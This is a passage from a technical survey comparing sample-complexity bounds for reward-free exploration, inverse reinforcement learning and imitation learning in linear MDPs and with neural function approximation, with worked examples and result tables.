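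Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, multiply this uncertainty by a factor of the order of dH and cap the result at H. This gives a bonus u. Before each episode, their learner does the following:

1. Set the reward for every move to u/H, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Working backwards from the last step, fit a linear function that predicts the value of the next state from the features of a move. Add the reward from step 1 and the full bonus u.
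3. Follow the policy that looks best under these values, and record the episode.

The bonus serves as a reward that draws the learner towards poorly covered directions. It is also used to allow for errors in the regression, so that the learner does not underestimate how much uncertainty it could find along some route. When the learner is given a real reward, it repeats the regression with that reward and the same recorded data.

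The method needs d³H⁶/ε² episodes, which does not depend on S or A. For the five rooms with H = 10 and ε = 0.5, that is 500 million episodes. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lowered the main term to d²H⁵/ε², or 10 million.

Their algorithm sorts directions by how hard they are to reach. If no policy reaches a group of directions in more than a fraction $2^{-i}$ of its episodes, the learner can be $2^i$ times less certain about that group, because errors there rarely matter. It needs $4^i$ times fewer observations, each of which takes about $2^i$ times as many episodes to collect. Hard groups therefore need fewer episodes than easy ones, and the total stays within a constant factor of the number needed for the easiest group. The algorithm also explores each step of the episode separately. The values it calculates for later steps are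 then independent of the data for the current step, which allows a smaller bonus and saves a factor of d.

However, the full bound has a second term, d^{9/2}H⁶/ε, which is 2.8 billion for the five rooms at ε = 0.5. This term makes the new bound higher than the older one until ε falls below about 0.09. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* (Hu et al., 2023) reduced the main term by another factor of H, to H⁴d²/ε², which is within a factor of H of the lower bound.

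### Why knowing the reward saves so little

Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that a learner needs at least on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes even if it knows the reward from the start. This lower bound grows with d at the same rate as their upper bound for preparing for all rewards at once. With few states, by contrast, preparing for every reward takes S times as many episodes as preparing for one.

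The lower bound comes from a problem in which the learner makes a single choice: it picks a direction φ of length 1 in d dimensions and reaches a rewarded state with probability 1/2 + θ·φ. All d entries of θ have the same small absolute value m, but the learner doesn't know their signs. The best direction matches every sign and raises the probability by $m\sqrt d$. For this gain to be on the order of ε, m must be about $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$.

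The learner has to spread each try's unit length over d coordinates, so their squared effects on the probability add up to only m² per try. Finding one sign requires a total squared effect of about 1, and finding most of them requires about d. The learner therefore needs d/m² = d²/ε² tries. If the rewarded state gives reward at each of H steps, the required accuracy rises by a factor of H and the number of tries by a factor of H².

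Knowing the reward doesn't help because the signs are hidden in the transitions, and the best action depends on all of them at once. The learner also has so many actions that it can always find one for which its errors add up instead of cancelling. In the earlier example with 500 observations, this happened only when someone chose the reward after seeing the counts, but here the planner's choice of action is enough.

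The claim in the title of Wagenmaker and colleagues' paper therefore holds only in the worst case. Their construction has an action in every direction, which few robots have. The problem of the robot on 20 cells is also a linear MDP, and the extra factor of 20 remains there. The claim also ignores factors of H, and the two bounds still differ by H³, or 1,000 for the five rooms. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect better proofs to close this gap.

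The result also requires features that describe the dynamics. Wang and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that only the values of moves under the best policy are linear in the features. Reward-free exploration can then take exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment. Under the same conditions, a learner that knows the reward needs only polynomially many, and so does a reward-free learner with a generative model.

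### Which policies can the learner evaluate?

The two-stage method works in small environments because the model learned in the first stage gives nearly the true value of every policy. With unlimited states, no amount of data can achieve this. For example, a policy could turn left at every position in the recorded data and right everywhere else. The learner would evaluate it as a policy that always turns left, but in new episodes it would almost always turn right.

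A learner in a linear MDP can still be accurate for policies with a simple description, such as those that choose the best action according to some linear function of the features, and this is enough for planning. The bonus keeps the planner's estimate at or above the best possible value, and after enough exploration the estimate exceeds the true value of the chosen policy by at most ε. The estimate is therefore within ε of the best value, which is the accuracy required to assess a reward with CATY-IRL.

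Imitation also requires an accurate estimate of the value of the expert's policy, which may have no simple description. But that policy was fixed before the learner explored, so it cannot depend on errors in the data. The proof by Xu and colleagues should therefore extend to linear MDPs if the learner considers only simple policies. Someone would still have to check that the model is accurate for each of these policies under every linear reward, not just the reward that policy was planned for.

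### A feasible set that one odd choice can destroy

For recovering the feasible reward set, the main obstacle is now learning about the expert rather than the environment. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, even in a linear MDP, the number of expert observations a learner needs is proportional to the number of states, S, even if the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state.

The proof needs only one decision. Suppose the robot starts in one of S positions with equal probability and leaves by a red or a blue door. The only feature is 1 for the red door and 0 for the blue one, so the reward is a single number θ for using the red door. An expert that always takes the red door is optimal for every θ of at least zero. Another expert does the same except in one position, where it takes the blue door. That choice is a mistake if θ is positive, and its other choices are mistakes if θ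 is negative, so this expert is optimal only when θ = 0. To find out which expert it is watching, the learner has to check on the order of S positions.

More generally, if no nonzero linear function ranks the expert's moves at least as high as the moves the expert avoids, the feasible set contains only the zero reward. A human expert with one odd habit could easily cause this.

Smoothness helps only if it applies to the expert's behavior. Lazzati and colleagues show that similar features in nearby states are not enough. If the expert's moves in nearby states also have similar features, the learner can ask for the expert's action at a grid of states and infer it everywhere else. But the grid may be enormous, and the learner has then learned the expert's whole policy.

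If the learner knows the expert's policy from the start, the number of episodes it needs no longer depends on S. The learner explores with the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues, fits the transitions by regression, and keeps every linear reward under which the expert is optimal in the fitted model. This takes about H⁵d²/ε² episodes. The learner must also know which states the expert visits, which is plausible if the expert is a computer program but not if it is a person.

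### Scoring rewards by their features

The compatibility score avoids the problem because it weights each mistake by how often that position comes up. If θ = 1, the expert with one odd choice loses a reward of 1 in one position out of S. With a million positions, its score is 0.000001, so the learner does not need to find the exception.

For the expert's value, CATY-IRL again needs only the average of each feature at each step, which comes to 50 numbers for the five rooms. It explores with the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues instead of RF-Express. The bounds are

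$$\frac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^5d^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes,}$$

or 20,000 and 10 million for the five rooms.

A direct calculation suggests that fewer demonstrations are enough. With N demonstrations, the estimate of the average feature vector at each step has an error of length about $1/\sqrt N$. The standard definition limits the reward's weight vector to length $\sqrt d$, so the error in value is at most about $\sqrt{d/N}$ per step and $H\sqrt{d/N}$ per episode. Setting the error per episode equal to ε gives N = H²d/ε², or 2,000 demonstrations.

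The number of episodes is more doubtful because it leaves out the second term in Wagenmaker and colleagues' bound, and that term dominates at ε = 0.5. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that the d² factor is unavoidable even for a few candidate rewards, but they have no lower bound for this task in linear MDPs.

### Merging states that behave alike

Xu and colleagues extend MB-TAIL to large environments by merging states into groups. If there are G groups, their bounds become

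$$\frac{H^{3/2}G}{\varepsilon}\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^3G^2A}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes.}$$

The method would therefore need the same 1,265 demonstrations and 6.4 million episodes for a building with a million positions in 20 groups as for the robot on its 20 cells.

The learner has to know the groups in advance. For any two states in a group, each action must earn the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group, and the expert must choose the same action in both. Areas of floor don't usually meet these conditions, since a robot next to a door is more likely to get through it than one at the far wall. The assumption suits states that differ only in irrelevant details, such as the colour of the walls. But the learner doesn't know the reward or the expert's policy, so it cannot check the conditions itself. The theorem also gives no guarantee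 when the states in a group are only roughly alike.

### Exploring while imitating

Like OAL, other methods for large environments update the policy and the reward as they explore. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) propose one called OGAPI in *Learning from Demonstration*. It uses a different kind of linearity, the linear mixture MDP, which they define in an earlier version of the paper, *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021). Here the features also depend on the next state, and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features, with d unknown weights per step. For example, an engineer may have five simulators of a robot in different states of wear, while the real robot behaves like an unknown mixture of them. In a linear MDP, the learner instead knows how to mix the components but not the components themselves.

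Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, study linear MDPs proper. For episodes of fixed length, their algorithm BRIG has one of the two players in the imitation game choose its best response in every round instead of adjusting gradually. A second algorithm, ILARL, handles tasks with no fixed end. It drops the assumption in earlier work that every policy the learner tries covers all feature directions by itself, and it did better than commonly used methods in their experiments with linear features.

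The table compares the main terms, with numbers for d = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.5.

| Method | Environment | Output | Demonstrations | Own episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATY-IRL | Linear MDP | Scores for rewards | $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ = 20,000 | $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ = 10 million |
| BRIG | Linear MDP | Policy | $H^2d/\epsilon^2$ = 2,000 | $H^4d^3/\epsilon^2$ = 5 million |
| OGAPI | Linear mixture MDP | Policy | $H^3d^2/\epsilon^2$ = 100,000 | $H^4d^3/\epsilon^2$ = 5 million |

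Behavioural cloning is again a strong competitor. Viano and colleagues list a bound of H²d/ε demonstrations, or 1,000 here, for an expert that always takes the action with the highest score under some linear function. For such an expert, cloning needs fewer demonstrations than BRIG and no episodes. But BRIG makes no assumption about the expert's policy. If the expert's choices follow no simple rule, a clone has to learn them state by state, while BRIG only has to match the expert's features on average. Exploration is therefore most useful when the expert's behaviour is more complicated than the environment.

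Exploring first might take fewer episodes than either imitation method. If the two-stage proof carries over to linear MDPs, the exploration method of Hu et al. would need H⁴d²/ε² episodes, a factor of d fewer than BRIG. The difference is also large in linear mixture MDPs. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang et al., 2023) shows that d²/ε² episodes are enough to plan for every reward if the total reward is at most 1, and that no method can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Rescaled to the robot's rewards, this is 10,000 episodes for the example. However, this result assumes that the transitions are the same at every step, whereas OGAPI allows them to change.

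### Neural networks

Few real tasks have features that make everything linear. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner use any class of value functions that meets certain conditions. The main condition is that, however the next states are valued, the class contains the function that gives each move's expected value. A move counts as uncertain if two functions in the class nearly match on all past data but differ on that move. The paper's algorithm, GFA-RFE, uses this difference as its exploration reward and gives noisy observations less weight.

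It needs H⁴d²/ε² episodes, where d now measures the complexity of the function class. For linear functions, this equals the bound of Hu et al. For the robot on 20 cells, the bound is 256 million episodes, 40 times as many as for RF-Express. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Kong, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier method with a larger bound, H⁶d⁴/ε², that takes less computation. It keeps a small sample of informative data and plans again only when that sample changes, so the number of times it plans grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

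Zhang and colleagues also tested a practical version of GFA-RFE that uses neural networks. This version trains several networks to predict the values of moves and uses the variance of their predictions as its measure of uncertainty. It explored without any reward in simulations of a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. A program then added a task's rewards to the recorded data, and the learner trained on that data without using the simulator again. The table compares its total reward, averaged over eight runs, with that of two other exploration methods, Disagreement and ICM. Disagreement looks for moves where several networks predict different next states, while ICM looks for moves whose outcome a single network predicted badly.

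| Task | GFA-RFE | Disagreement | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 925 | 726 | 466 |
| Walker, walk | 826 | 851 | 411 |
| Walker, run | 339 | 340 | 108 |
| Walker, flip | 554 | 570 | 177 |
| Four-legged, stand | 867 | 953 | 207 |
| Four-legged, walk | 726 | 720 | 94 |
| Four-legged, run | 460 | 524 | 93 |
| Four-legged, jump | 719 | 829 | 89 |

These results show that reward-free data can support quite different tasks in environments with continuous states, and that the choice of exploration reward matters a lot. They are weaker evidence for the theory behind GFA-RFE, because GFA-RFE ranked first among the eight methods only on the walker's standing task, while Disagreement ranked first on six of the eight tasks.

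The tests also cover only the first stage, since the learner was given the rewards rather than inferring them from an expert. People defined these rewards without looking at the data, whereas an adversarial imitation method may well find the places where the networks are wrong. Lazzati and colleagues report no experiments with CATY-IRL, and Xu and colleagues tried MB-TAIL only on the 20 states of Reset Cliff, so neither group tested the two stages together at scale. A direct test would give an imitation method the data that GFA-RFE or Disagreement recorded, along with a few dozen demonstrations of running, and measure how well the resulting policy runs in the simulator.
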